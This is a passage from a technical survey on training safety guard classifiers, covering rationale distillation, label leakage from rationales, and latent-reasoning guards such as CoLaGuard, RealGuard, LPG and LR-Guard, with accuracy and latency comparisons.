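Suppose the rationale for the novelist's prompt ends with "so this request is harmful." A teacher that reads this sentence can predict the label from it alone. It might give every harmful example a score of 12 and every harmless one −12. At T = 4 and λ = 0.5, the student's targets are then 0.976 for all harmful examples and 0.024 for all harmless ones. Training on such targets is label smoothing, which requires neither a teacher nor rationales. Raising the temperature changes the two constants but still doesn't separate hard examples from easy ones.

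Safety data is especially prone to this problem because the model that writes the rationales is often given the correct label. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes giving the model a safety policy, the input and the correct decision, then discarding rationales that fail to justify that decision. This is sensible for ConsisGuard because it writes out its reasoning when deployed. But a teacher trained on the remaining rationales could predict nearly every label from the rationale alone.

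Some common safeguards don't catch a teacher that copies the label from the rationale. To train LR-Guard, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* applies full distillation only where the teacher's prediction matches the correct label. This protects the student from the teacher's mistakes, but a teacher that copies the label always matches it.

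A developer can check for leakage in three ways:

- **Look at the spread of soft labels within each class.** If nearly all harmful examples get the same value, the scores add nothing. Where several annotators labeled a prompt, the teacher should also be less certain about the prompts that divided them.
- **Swap the argument.** A larger model writes a rationale for the wrong label on some obvious cases. If the teacher's score follows the rationale even for a blunt request to build a bomb, the teacher is ignoring the prompt.
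- **Average the scores away.** The developer replaces every soft label with the average for its class and trains the student again. If the new student does as well, the individual scores were worthless.

Testing whether a classifier can predict the label from the rationale alone is less informative. A good rationale includes the facts that decide the case, so a classifier should be able to predict the label fairly well even if the rationale never states it.

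The simplest remedy is to remove the verdict from the rationale. The prompt in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* bans verdict words from the explanation and makes the writer put its answer on a separate line after an end marker, so a program can cut the answer off. *EKLAV* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) deletes whole sentences that contain a verdict from the part of the reasoning it gives as a hint, and leaves the hint empty if no sentences remain. A one-sided argument can still reveal the label, so it is safer to have the writer produce the rationale without seeing the label, or to give the teacher the best case for each side.

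A large teacher can also memorize its training labels, and its scores on those examples then approach 0 and 1 even if the rationales reveal nothing about the label. To prevent this, the developer uses held-out folds, splitting the data into, say, five parts and scoring each part with a teacher trained on the other four. Folds don't help when the rationales state the label, because a teacher that has learned on four parts to look for "this request is harmful" will find the same sentence in the fifth.

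### What the student cannot recover

A teacher can also have information that the prompt doesn't contain. Suppose a platform's annotators see each user's account history, and two users send the shopkeeper's question about security tags in identical words. The teacher's soft label is 0.1 for the user with a verified shop account and 0.9 for the user with a history of asking how to steal. The student gets the same text in both cases, so its loss is lowest if it outputs 0.5. In general, the best a student can do is learn the average soft label over all cases with the same input.

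Lopez-Paz and colleagues simulated four kinds of privileged information. Each run used 200 training examples with 50 features, and the distilled student trained on soft labels alone. The table gives average accuracy over 100 runs.

| Information given to the teacher | Teacher | Student, labels only | Student, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary, where the labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
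| The inputs without the noise that the student sees | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that decide every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Three deciding features, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

Distillation worked when the information described the rule that connects inputs to labels. It failed when the teacher saw noise-free inputs, because the student has no way to remove the noise from its own. (The two-point difference there is not statistically significant.)

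The last row is the closest to a safety rationale, which points to different words in each prompt. The student in this simulation was a linear classifier, which has to give each feature the same weight in every example. A language model can weigh words differently in each prompt, so it may be able to learn what the linear student could not.

The same distinction applies to policies. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a small guard for AI agents that operate phone apps. Its teacher, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reads detailed rules for each app and many worked examples, while the student trains with a much shorter prompt that leaves them out. The student can learn these rules because the same ones apply across many training examples. An account history applies to one user, so there is nothing general to learn from it. (MobileGrail's student also learns to write the teacher's rationales, so it doesn't test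 soft labels alone.)

Rationales that a model writes from the prompt alone contain no facts hidden from the student, but the student may still be too small to work out for itself what they state.

The amount of data also affects how much distillation helps. When Lopez-Paz and colleagues gave the teacher full-size images of handwritten digits and the student smaller versions, distillation helped with 300 and 500 examples, but the benefit diminished with more. In a test on color photographs, distilling 300 labeled images brought no gain, and the student improved only when the teacher also scored the rest of the 50,000 training images, which had no labels. A guard developer could do the same by training the teacher on a small labeled set and having it score many unlabeled prompts, each with a newly written rationale. These rationales could not leak the labels, because their writer would not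 have any.

### A proof for time series

Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021) prove in *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* that privileged information helps in one special case. They predict a later outcome from measurements taken at the start. One task is to predict what cognitive score a patient at risk of Alzheimer's disease will have after 48 months. The training data also includes visits at 12, 24 and 36 months, which a doctor wouldn't have when making the prediction.

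The direct method fits one linear regression from the first measurements to the outcome. Karlsson and colleagues instead fit a regression from each visit to the next, and another from the last visit to the outcome, and multiply the coefficients together:

θ̂_chain = Â₁ Â₂ ⋯ Â_{T−1} β̂.

In use, the chained model needs only the first measurements. Under the paper's assumptions both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many datasets, and their mean squared errors are related by

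MSE(θ̂_chain) = MSE(θ̂_direct) − E[Var(θ̂_direct | θ̂_chain)].

The chained estimate is never worse on average, because a variance can't be negative. This result is exact for datasets of a given size, whereas the earlier theory only bounds the error up to unknown constants.

The strict assumptions are that each visit depends only on the one before it, the outcome depends only on the last visit, all the relationships are linear, and the noise is Gaussian and equally large in every direction. If these conditions fail, the chained estimate can be biased even when the direct one is not. For example, if the middle measurement is the square of the first, and the outcome is noise plus the square root of the middle one, then for positive values the outcome equals the first measurement plus noise. The direct regression fits this relationship perfectly, but the chained method fits straight lines to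 a square and a square root and gets both wrong.

Outside the ideal case, a developer therefore trades bias against variance. On air-pollution data from Chinese cities, chaining improved a six-hour forecast at every sample size but made a 24-hour forecast worse. Karlsson and colleagues also prove that distillation with the chained model as teacher gives a weighted average,

θ̂_distilled = λ θ̂_direct + (1 − λ) θ̂_chain,

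where λ is now the weight on the real outcomes. Choosing λ well gives a result at least as good as either method alone, and on a 12-hour forecast the distilled models did best.

Safety classification breaks almost all of these assumptions. Labels don't depend linearly on text, and a short rationale rarely contains everything in the prompt that bears on the label. A rationale written to justify a known label also comes after the label, whereas the intermediate visits come between the start and the outcome. The theorem shows that an intermediate description can make learning more efficient, but it gives no reason to expect a gain for a safety classifier.

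### Privileged information in language models

Several studies from 2026 test privileged information on language models in mathematics, coding, search ranking and agent tasks. Their student models write out actions or reasoning at inference. The results can suggest what to try with a safety classifier, but they don't measure how rationales affect one that outputs only labels.

The most favorable results come from Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. They wanted a small model to learn from a larger one whose actions are visible but whose reasoning is hidden. In their method, π-Distill, a single model plays both roles. As the teacher it reads a record of the larger model's actions, and as the student it doesn't. The training objective is

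J = α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student.

Both terms reward success on the task and penalize differences between the two roles. Penaloza and colleagues also tried on-policy self-distillation, where the student acts and a penalty keeps its actions close to what the teacher would have done. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Travel planning | Retail customer service |
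|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| SFT on the larger model's full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill, both roles trained equally (α = 0.5) | 41.1% | 30.6% |

The gain over reinforcement learning alone is large, though the travel-planning result for π-Distill varied by about seven points between runs. These tasks also suit privileged information unusually well, because the untrained model fails most of them and a record of what worked gives it successes to learn from. A guard model, by contrast, already has the correct label for every training example.

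Penaloza and colleagues varied how much the record revealed. With π-Distill, the student generally gained less when the extra information initially changed the model's behavior more. Some hints made the untrained teacher worse. In those cases, training only the student failed, but training the teacher too could still make the hints useful. A guard developer should likewise check that the teacher classifies better with the rationale than without it. The rationales used for this check should not state the verdict, because any teacher that can copy the answer will pass.

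In EKLAV, Singh and colleagues put a larger model's reasoning in the student's training input but calculate the loss only on the final answer, so the student learns from the reasoning without having to reproduce it. On a set of passage-ranking tasks, this beat training the student to write the reasoning in 41 of 48 comparisons, with average gains of 2.2 to 3.1 points for the four models tested.

They also trained a table-ranking model on answers alone. Each score below is an average over four benchmarks on a 100-point scale, and is higher when relevant tables are ranked nearer the top.

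| Training of Qwen3-8B | Familiar benchmarks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 84.2 |
| Answers only | 63.0 | 85.0 |
| Reasoning and answers | 66.4 | 87.5 |
| EKLAV | 67.4 | 90.5 |

Comparing EKLAV with answers-only training is useful because the loss covers the same tokens in both. EKLAV scored higher on all eight benchmarks. Its lead on the four unfamiliar ones averaged 5.5 points, but most of that came from a set of airline tables, where it led by 17.8 points. On the other three it led by 0.5 to 2.0. EKLAV also beat training on the reasoning, partly because it avoided broken output, which is scored as zero. On one benchmark, 14.5% of the answers from the model trained on the reasoning were unreadable. Singh and colleagues also report that early results on mathematics were the opposite.

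EKLAV's students still write their own reasoning before they answer, so a label-only guard trained this way would run into the format mismatch again.

### Does better information make a better teacher?

Three other studies examine on-policy self-distillation for mathematics. The student writes a solution after seeing only the problem. A frozen copy of the same model sees both the problem and a worked solution, and computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's solution. The student then trains to match those probabilities. The natural explanation for any improvement is that the student has learned something from the worked solution.

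*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing what the teacher reads. The table shows the average change in accuracy across five models, in percentage points, for two limits on the length of the student's training answers.

| Teacher's extra information | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
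| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

At the longer limit, giving the teacher a solution to the wrong problem worked as well as giving it the right one. Giving it only the final answer, which is the closest thing here to a leaked label, worked worst of the three. It hardly mattered whether that answer was correct. In a further test on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 39.9% with correct answers and 42.2% with systematically wrong ones. A larger gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities does not necessarily mean the student learns more. Adding full reasoning to the worked solution widened that gap but lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 35.3% to 30.8%.

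*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) found that teachers could use a worked solution to solve problems, but that the information was lost when they judged partial solutions. With the worked solution, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 1% to 64% on problems it had failed 12 times in a row. But when teachers with the worked solution judged partial solutions that contained an error, they spotted the error in only 13% to 26% of cases.

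Qiu and Agarwal also trained students with teachers that read only the problem. The largest gains came when the teacher reasoned at length before answering and the student did not. In that setup, students of the problem-only teachers scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher at the three model sizes than students whose teachers also read the solution, although the smallest difference could be chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from the teacher's reasoning, whether or not it had read the solution. The solution can still help. In a setting where a problem-only teacher would have taught nothing, a modified method that discounts the signal coming from the solution alone raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

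The form of the information the teacher reads may matter more than the amount. In *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a structured outline of the starting point, the goal, the constraints and the steps between them instead of the worked solution. Average accuracy was 1.8 to 2.6 points higher than with the full solution at three model sizes. The 4B model did not improve over its untrained version when the outline was for a different problem. On new problems, students referred to a solution they couldn't see in 0.4% of answers when their teacher had read the outline, compared with 2.2% when it had read the full solution.

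These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Zhao and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each benchmark using that benchmark's own scores. In another of their analyses, which used a single checkpoint per method, the outline's advantage was −0.7, 0.0 and +0.7 points.

### Game chat and a direct test for guards

Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, come closer to a test on safety data. Their classifier, RAKSHAK, sorts chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six classes, from harmless to extremist. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote rationales for 5,000 of the 59,284 training messages, and Karki and colleagues appended each one to its message as extra input. In use, RAKSHAK reads only the message and outputs a class.

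RAKSHAK's F1, averaged equally over the six classes, was 0.588, compared with 0.551 for a simpler classifier trained on the same messages. But RAKSHAK also has a loss that pulls messages of the same class together and two extra output layers for threats and extremism. As Karki and colleagues acknowledge, the 3.7-point gain therefore can't be credited to the rationales.

There is reason to doubt that the rationales helped. The sample rationale in the paper names the correct class, so the classifier could copy the answer without learning anything from the message. Karki and colleagues also gave proportionally more rationales to the rare classes, where the classifier most needed to learn from the messages. And because RAKSHAK has no separate teacher, it never converts the rationales into soft labels that would remain after the rationale text is removed.

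Ferrao and colleagues did use a separate teacher, but their students learn to write its reasoning. Testing generalized distillation on a guard would take four students with the same base model, examples and training schedule:

| Student | Training target |
|---|---|
| A | Hard labels |
| B | Labels softened by the same amount for every example in a class |
| C | Hard labels mixed with scores from a teacher that reads only the prompt |
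| D | Hard labels mixed with scores from the same kind of teacher, trained to read the prompt and the rationale |

D could outperform A because of label smoothing or ordinary distillation, since a larger teacher's scores often help a small student even without rationales. Only the difference between D and C measures what the rationales add. The two teachers should be the same size and score examples from held-out folds, and the rationales should come from a writer that hasn't seen the labels.

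## Replacing written reasoning with hidden computation

A soft label reduces a rationale to one number. Several guards from 2026 keep more of the rationale by using it to train a few latent steps that run before the label. Six or ten latent steps take far less time than 280 tokens of text. But such a guard does more computation than a plain classifier, so a gain in accuracy could come from the rationales, the extra computation, or both.

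### From written steps to latent steps

Written reasoning shows a language model how to reach the answer during training and serves as a scratchpad when the model is used. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) replaced the scratchpad with computation in the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. Their student model learned from a teacher model that reasoned in writing, then answered without writing any steps.

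Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that needs no separate teacher. They first train a model to write the reasoning tokens z₁, …, z_m and then the answer y. They then delete the reasoning a few tokens at a time, from the beginning, and keep training. Once s tokens are gone, the loss is

L = −log p(z_{s+1}, …, z_m, y | x).

At the end of training, only −log p(y | x) remains, which is the loss of a model trained on answers alone. The two models do the same amount of computation at inference and differ only in how they were trained.

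Each deletion changes the loss abruptly, which can make training unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimizer's running estimates of gradient size whenever they delete another token. They also delete a few extra tokens at random about 2% of the time, so that the model trains on some examples of the next stage before it begins.

| Task and model | Trained on answers only | Reasoning deleted gradually | Reasoning written out in use |
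|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying nine-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| School mathematics, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| School mathematics, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| School mathematics, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The first two columns of results show that reasoning in the training data can help a model that never writes any. The size of the benefit is hard to predict, though, since it was 13 points for Mistral and 3 for Phi-3 on the same problems. Long multiplication also follows one fixed procedure, while the reason a prompt is harmful varies from prompt to prompt.

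*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that replaces the deleted reasoning text with latent steps. A language model normally turns its last hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary, picks one token, and takes that token's embedding (the vector that represents it) as its next input. In a latent step, the model instead takes the hidden state itself as its next input.

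A written sentence about the shopkeeper's question has to describe the user as either a shop owner or a thief with a cover story. A hidden state could in principle represent both possibilities until later steps favor one. Hao and colleagues report something similar on a logic dataset that requires planning, where GPT-2 answered more accurately with latent steps than with written ones.

Coconut training also goes in stages. At stage k, latent steps replace the first k steps of written reasoning, and the loss covers only the remaining text and the answer. The latent steps have no training targets of their own, so the model learns to fill them with whatever helps it predict what follows. Training is slow because n latent steps require n + 1 sequential passes through the model. In use, a latent step takes about as much compute as writing one token, so the method saves compute by needing only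 a few of them.

### CoLaGuard: one reasoning step at a time

Sai and colleagues adapted Coconut to safety classification in May 2026. To build CoLaGuard, they removed the refusal labels from GuardReasoner's training data and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs to write the reasoning and then the labels. Each further epoch replaced one more reasoning step with a latent step. About 80% of the examples have six reasoning steps or fewer, so they stopped at six latent steps and used one last epoch to remove the remaining reasoning text from the longer examples.

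For the shopkeeper's question, with an illustrative three-step rationale, the training sequence changes as follows:

| Stage | After the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | "The user's shop is losing stock." "Knowing how tags come off would help in choosing better ones." "The user asks for no help in stealing." "Prompt: unharmful" |
| 1 | z₁, "Knowing how tags come off would help in choosing better ones." "The user asks for no help in stealing." "Prompt: unharmful" |
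| 2 | z₁, z₂, "The user asks for no help in stealing." "Prompt: unharmful" |
| 3 | z₁, z₂, z₃, "Prompt: unharmful" |

The loss at stage k is

L_k = −log p(r_{k+1}, …, r_m, y | x, z₁, …, z_k),

where r₁, …, r_m are the steps of the rationale. In the final stage the loss covers the labels alone, so a long rationale can no longer outweigh them. The format mismatch disappears too, because the model trains on exactly the sequence it will see in use.

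A pretrained model expects token embeddings as input, and a hidden state may look quite unlike any of them. Sai and colleagues therefore mix the hidden state with an embedding built from the model's own prediction, a technique they took from *Latent Thoughts Tuning* by Liu, Min and Cheng (2026). From the previous hidden state h, the model computes the probability of each possible next token. It keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, rescales these to sum to 1, and averages the embeddings:

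e_pred = Σ_v p̃(v | h) e(v).

Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for "owner", 0.30 for "shop", 0.15 for "thief" and 0.05 for everything else. The first three tokens stay, with rescaled weights of 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. The next input is then

e_in = g(α h + (1 − α) e_pred),

where g is a small trainable network. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.6 early in training, so the finished guard uses 60% hidden state and 40% predicted embedding.

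The table gives average F1 on prompts and responses, counting each benchmark equally, and the time per query on one H100.

| Model, eight billion parameters | Average F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.55 | 111 ms |
| Plain Coconut, six latent steps | 81.82 | – |
| CoLaGuard, latent steps removed at test time | 80.92 | 236 ms |
| CoLaGuard, two steps | 82.31 | 256 ms |
| CoLaGuard, four steps | 82.43 | 294 ms |
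| CoLaGuard, all six steps | 83.78 | 342 ms |
| GuardReasoner, written reasoning | 83.77 | 4,408 ms |

CoLaGuard matches GuardReasoner's average score in about a thirteenth of the time. It does worse on ToxicChat's real user queries, with an F1 of 75.3 against 78.8, but makes up the difference on smaller benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues retested both models for *RealGuard*, weighting benchmarks by size, CoLaGuard scored 1.6 points lower than GuardReasoner on prompts and 0.7 points higher on responses.

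Sai and colleagues got the score of 80.92 by removing the latent steps from a guard that had already been trained to use six of them before outputting its labels. The drop of almost three points shows that this guard uses the steps, but a model trained without them might have learned to do without them.

Sai and colleagues also attribute the disabled model's 5.4-point lead over Llama Guard 3 to training on reasoning. But Llama Guard 3 was trained on different data, and they did not train a label-only model on GuardReasoner's examples for comparison.

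Plain Coconut, without the mixed embeddings, scored two points lower than CoLaGuard with the same six steps. Its hidden states barely changed between steps, and on average they already separated harmful from harmless examples at the first step. CoLaGuard's states kept changing, and the two groups moved apart gradually. Sai and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixing makes the steps useful. It could also mean that the task needs little extra computation, since plain Coconut, whose latent steps did almost nothing, still came within two points of a guard that writes out its reasoning.

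CoLaGuard's six latent steps add 106 milliseconds, or about 18 each, which is close to the 15 milliseconds GuardReasoner takes per written token. CoLaGuard spends the other 236 milliseconds reading the input and writing the labels, which take about 13 tokens, compared with fewer than 4 for Llama Guard 3. A shorter label format could therefore save about as much time as removing every latent step, with no obvious loss of accuracy.

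### RealGuard: deciding when to stop

CoLaGuard runs six steps on every input, even a plainly harmful one such as a request for a bomb recipe. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this in RealGuard, released in August 2026. The LR-Guard paper cites RealGuard under its earlier title, *LatentGuard*. Liu and colleagues started from the finished GuardReasoner models and replaced the rationale for one task at a time, first prompt harm, then refusal, then response harm. They replaced each task's rationale with a single latent step, so the model had three latent steps by the end of training.

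In use, the guard may run more or fewer. After each step it computes the probability that the next token is a marker for the end of reasoning:

p_k = p(end marker | x, h₁, …, h_k).

It stops as soon as p_k exceeds 0.7, or after six steps. Across eleven benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 1.61 steps, the 3B model 3.26 and the 1B model 2.68.

The models do not appear to run more latent steps on harder inputs. The 8B model's highest average was 3.1 steps, on the blunt requests in SimpleSafetyTests, while it averaged 1.06 on WildGuard's test set, which has many disguised requests. The 1B model's step count seems to depend on whether the benchmark includes chatbot responses. It averaged between 3.8 and 5.4 steps on the five benchmarks used only for prompts, and at most 1.11 on the six that include responses. Training gives the models little basis for learning when to stop, because in the last stage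 the end marker always follows the third latent step, however hard the example is.

Stopping early also saves little time. In Liu and colleagues' own measurements, RealGuard-8B took 57 milliseconds per input and CoLaGuard-8B, which always runs six steps, took 59 milliseconds. RealGuard also outputs a refusal label, which takes up some of the time it saves.

RealGuard's accuracy results are more useful, because Liu and colleagues trained several controls with the same starting point and settings. The scores are F1 averaged over the three tasks.

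| Further training of GuardReasoner | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
| Labels only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| Written rationales, then labels | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| Three latent steps from the start, then labels | 82.18 | 84.03 | 83.97 |
| Latent steps replacing the rationales in stages (RealGuard) | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

These controls roughly separate the effect of extra computation from that of extra supervision. The models in the second and fourth rows are both trained on labels without written reasoning, but only those in the fourth have latent steps, which add 0.7, 1.1 and 1.0 points at the three sizes. The models in the fifth row end with the same latent steps but reach them by way of the rationales, which adds another 0.5, 0.4 and 1.1 points. On these figures, the rationales account for roughly a quarter to a half of RealGuard's advantage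 over further training on labels.

This split is tentative because each control is a single run. At 8B, training on labels alone made the model a point worse, so the shared settings may have been a poor fit for label-only training. Most importantly, every version began as GuardReasoner, which had already learned from all the rationales, so the controls measure what a second round with the rationales adds. Repeating the controls from an ordinary Llama model would show the effect of learning from the rationales for the first time.

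### LPG: separate steps for intent and policy

CoLaGuard and RealGuard don't specify what each latent step should represent. Li and colleagues thought this too loose for a guard that has to apply a supplied list of rules. They also thought it too strict to make the latent steps reproduce a rationale word for word, since the same intent or rule can be worded in many ways. LPG, from May 2026, instead gives each part of the analysis its own latent steps and trains them to capture the gist of that part.

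LPG uses four latent steps to identify what the user is trying to do and six more to identify which rules apply, then outputs its verdict.

Between latent steps, a small trained network converts each hidden state into the next input. CoLaGuard uses the mixed embedding for the same purpose.

Each training example comes with an analysis of intent and policy written by Qwen3-32B, and a short summary of each part. According to the training pseudocode, the 4B model reads the full analysis, and its own hidden states during that reading become the targets for its latent version. This avoids having to match hidden states from the 32B model, which have a different size.

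The most important target is the position where the verdict begins. For each of the model's N layers, the loss compares the state h_l reached through latent steps with the state h*_l reached after reading the analysis:

L_answer = (1/N) Σ_l d(h_l, h*_l) / σ(h*_l).

Here d is a smoothed absolute difference, and dividing by the standard deviation σ keeps layers with large values from dominating. The other losses, described earlier, cover the last latent step of each part (L_stage, at the top layer only), the summaries (L_summary) and the full written analysis (L_written). With the loss on the verdict, the total is

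L = 2 L_verdict + 10 (L_answer + 0.1 L_stage) + 0.5 L_summary + L_written.

This way of matching hidden states comes from CODI, a method for general reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI as training a student to give the correct answer and to match its hidden states to those of a teacher that reasons in words.

In the shopkeeper example, after the model reads that the user asks for no help in stealing, it is in a state from which it will write "safe". The loss pushes the latent version toward the same state. This means matching about 92,000 numbers per example (36 layers of 2,560 values each), whereas a soft label is a single number. It is unclear how much of this information concerns the reasons. Qwen3-32B wrote its analysis to justify a verdict it had already seen, so the state just after that analysis may mostly encode the verdict.

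The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks that supply a policy with each example, and the average time on an A100 processor handling one input at a time. GuardSet-X gives one rule per example, while DynaBench gives long lists of rules, which Li and colleagues altered as described earlier.

| Guard | GuardSet-X | Altered DynaBench | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 63.05% | 238 ms |
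| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.25% | 65.01% | 8,383 ms |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 71.82% | 1,296 ms |
| LPG-4B | 96.85% | 72.19% | 748 ms |

LPG averages 84.5% accuracy, almost eight points above DynaGuard-8B, and an F1 of 77.9 against 68.2. Nearly all of the accuracy lead comes from GuardSet-X, and LPG trained on 7,491 examples from that dataset. On DynaBench, which both guards trained on, LPG's lead is two examples out of about 543. On the original DynaBench, LPG is more accurate than the smaller DynaGuard-4B (73.9% against 71.8%) but has a lower F1 (61.3 against 69.9).

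Li and colleagues also removed each loss in turn and measured accuracy on GuardSet-X. Removing L_answer lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points, the largest drop they report. That would put LPG at about 77%, barely above the 75.6% that Qwen3-4B reaches with no guard training. Training on 40,000 labeled examples, thousands of them from this dataset, should improve a model by more than a point or two even without hidden-state matching. The learning rate was one millionth, which is low for the kind of partial fine-tuning they used, so the model may have learned too slowly without its most heavily weighted loss. The result shows that LPG's training recipe depends on matching the answer position, but not that a well-tuned guard without this loss would do 20 points worse.

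Each latent step adds a pass through the model, so choosing the number of steps means trading accuracy against speed. On DynaBench, the chosen setting of ten steps takes 871 milliseconds per input and is about four points more accurate than using none. The most accurate setting takes 1,344 milliseconds, about half a second longer, and gets about seven more answers right than ten steps do on the whole test set. Written reasoning takes nearly five times as long as ten latent steps and is less than a point more accurate.

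Latent steps also make a guard's answers more repeatable. Li and colleagues ran each model 15 times on 100 DynaBench examples, with different random seeds and temperatures. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.27 points for LPG and 2.65 points for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. LPG samples only a few verdict tokens, while each sampled word of a written rationale can change everything after it. Repeatability matters to an operator who has to explain why the same message passed one day and was blocked the next. Setting the temperature to zero would also remove most of the variation.

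### LR-Guard: 32 tokens in one pass

Recurrent latent steps have to run one after another. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* introduced LR-Guard in October 2026, which avoids this. The group that built ARBITER also built LR-Guard, with ARBITER as its teacher.

ARBITER weighs two readings of a prompt before it decides. Islam and colleagues limited each reading to 24 tokens and the comparison to 40 when they generated the training data. For the shopkeeper's question, a trace might go like this:

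| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Safe reading | "A shop owner who is losing stock wants to know how tags fail in order to choose better ones." |
| Unsafe reading | "A thief claims to own a shop in order to learn how to remove tags." |
| Comparison | "The prompt reports losses and does not ask for help in stealing. The safe reading has more support." |
| Winner | "safe" |

A final field repeats the label and lists the words that make an unsafe prompt unsafe. The two readings are supposed to keep the model from settling on one interpretation too soon and then arguing for it.

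LR-Guard replaces the trace with 32 special tokens, eight for the safe reading, eight for the unsafe one and sixteen for the comparison. Their embeddings are learned in training and are the same for every prompt. The software appends the tokens to the prompt, and the model processes everything in a single pass. Each token can draw on the prompt and the tokens before it, so the comparison tokens can use both readings. The guard then writes the winner and the final fields.

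Processing the tokens in parallel is faster, but it limits what they can compute. Within one pass, a layer can use only the results of the layers below it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and LR-Guard's extra tokens allow more computation at each layer but don't add layers. CoLaGuard feeds its results back to the first layer at each of its six steps, which allows about seven times as many layers of computation in sequence. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens helped on problems that split into parallel parts, but did not extend a model's abilities as written reasoning can. The cases for the two sides can be built in parallel, but comparing them has to come afterward, so LR-Guard has to fit both steps into the same 32 layers.

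Three kinds of loss train LR-Guard together:

L = L_teacher + L_labels + L_traces.

The first makes LR-Guard imitate ARBITER. A learned weighted average condenses ARBITER's hidden states for each part of its trace into one vector, h_i, and does the same for LR-Guard's tokens, z_i. The loss is lowest when the two point in the same direction:

L_align = Σ_i (1 − cos(h_i, z_i)), for i = safe, unsafe, comparison.

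L_teacher adds a term that matches ARBITER's probabilities for the final label. When ARBITER gets an example wrong, training drops this term and the one that matches the comparison. It only cuts the weight on the two readings to a quarter, because an argument for each side can still be useful when the teacher picks the wrong side.

L_labels covers the correct winner, the final label and the marked words. L_traces trains a separate add-on to write ARBITER's text from LR-Guard's internal state. The gradients from L_traces also adjust the 32 tokens. The add-on runs only when someone asks for an explanation.

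The table gives F1 on harmful prompts, averaged over three training runs, with ARBITER's score first and LR-Guard's second.

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.2 → 88.0 | 84.2 → 82.9 | 71.8 → 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 → 82.3 | 89.1 → 88.9 | 68.0 → 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 → 79.4 | 73.4 → 73.8 | 82.3 → 83.7 |

LR-Guard and ARBITER are about equally accurate. LR-Guard scores higher in six of the nine combinations, and its overall average is 79.8 to ARBITER's 79.6. Islam and colleagues' model without reasoning, which has the same Llama base, averaged 78.3 on the same combinations. LR-Guard's 1.5-point advantage over that model could come from the teacher, the extra tokens or the loss, since the model without reasoning was trained without the loss weighting that gives the label its proper share.

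### What the swap test shows

LR-Guard's developers also tested whether the 32 tokens affect the decision. They replaced a test prompt's hidden states at these positions, in every layer, with those from another prompt of similar length that LR-Guard had classified correctly. They then measured how the probability of the correct label changed.

States from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered this probability, and states from a prompt with the same label raised it on average. So the tokens influence the decision. This is better evidence than a picture of hidden states, because it comes from changing the states and observing the effect.

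It is weaker evidence that the tokens contain reasoning, because swapping in hidden states from a prompt on a different topic helped on average. If the hidden states from a harmless question about killing weeds held an argument about weeds, they should be of little help in judging the shopkeeper's question about security tags. The improvement would be expected if the tokens mainly carry a verdict, and if the donor states, which all came from correctly classified prompts, carry a more reliable verdict than some of the states they replaced.

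Swapping only some of the tokens would be more informative. If the eight tokens for the unsafe reading encode an argument specific to the prompt, replacing them with those from an unrelated prompt should make the classifier less confident that a harmful prompt is unsafe. If they encode only a general signal of danger, the swap should make little difference.

### How much time LR-Guard saves

The developers timed both guards on one H100. In the table, "verdict" means the winner alone, and "full output" adds the final label and the cited words.

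| Output | Inputs at once | ARBITER | LR-Guard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1 | 9,360 ms | 70 ms | 133 |
| Full output | 1 | 9,821 ms | 505 ms | 19 |
| Verdict | 50 | 558 ms | 25 ms | 23 |
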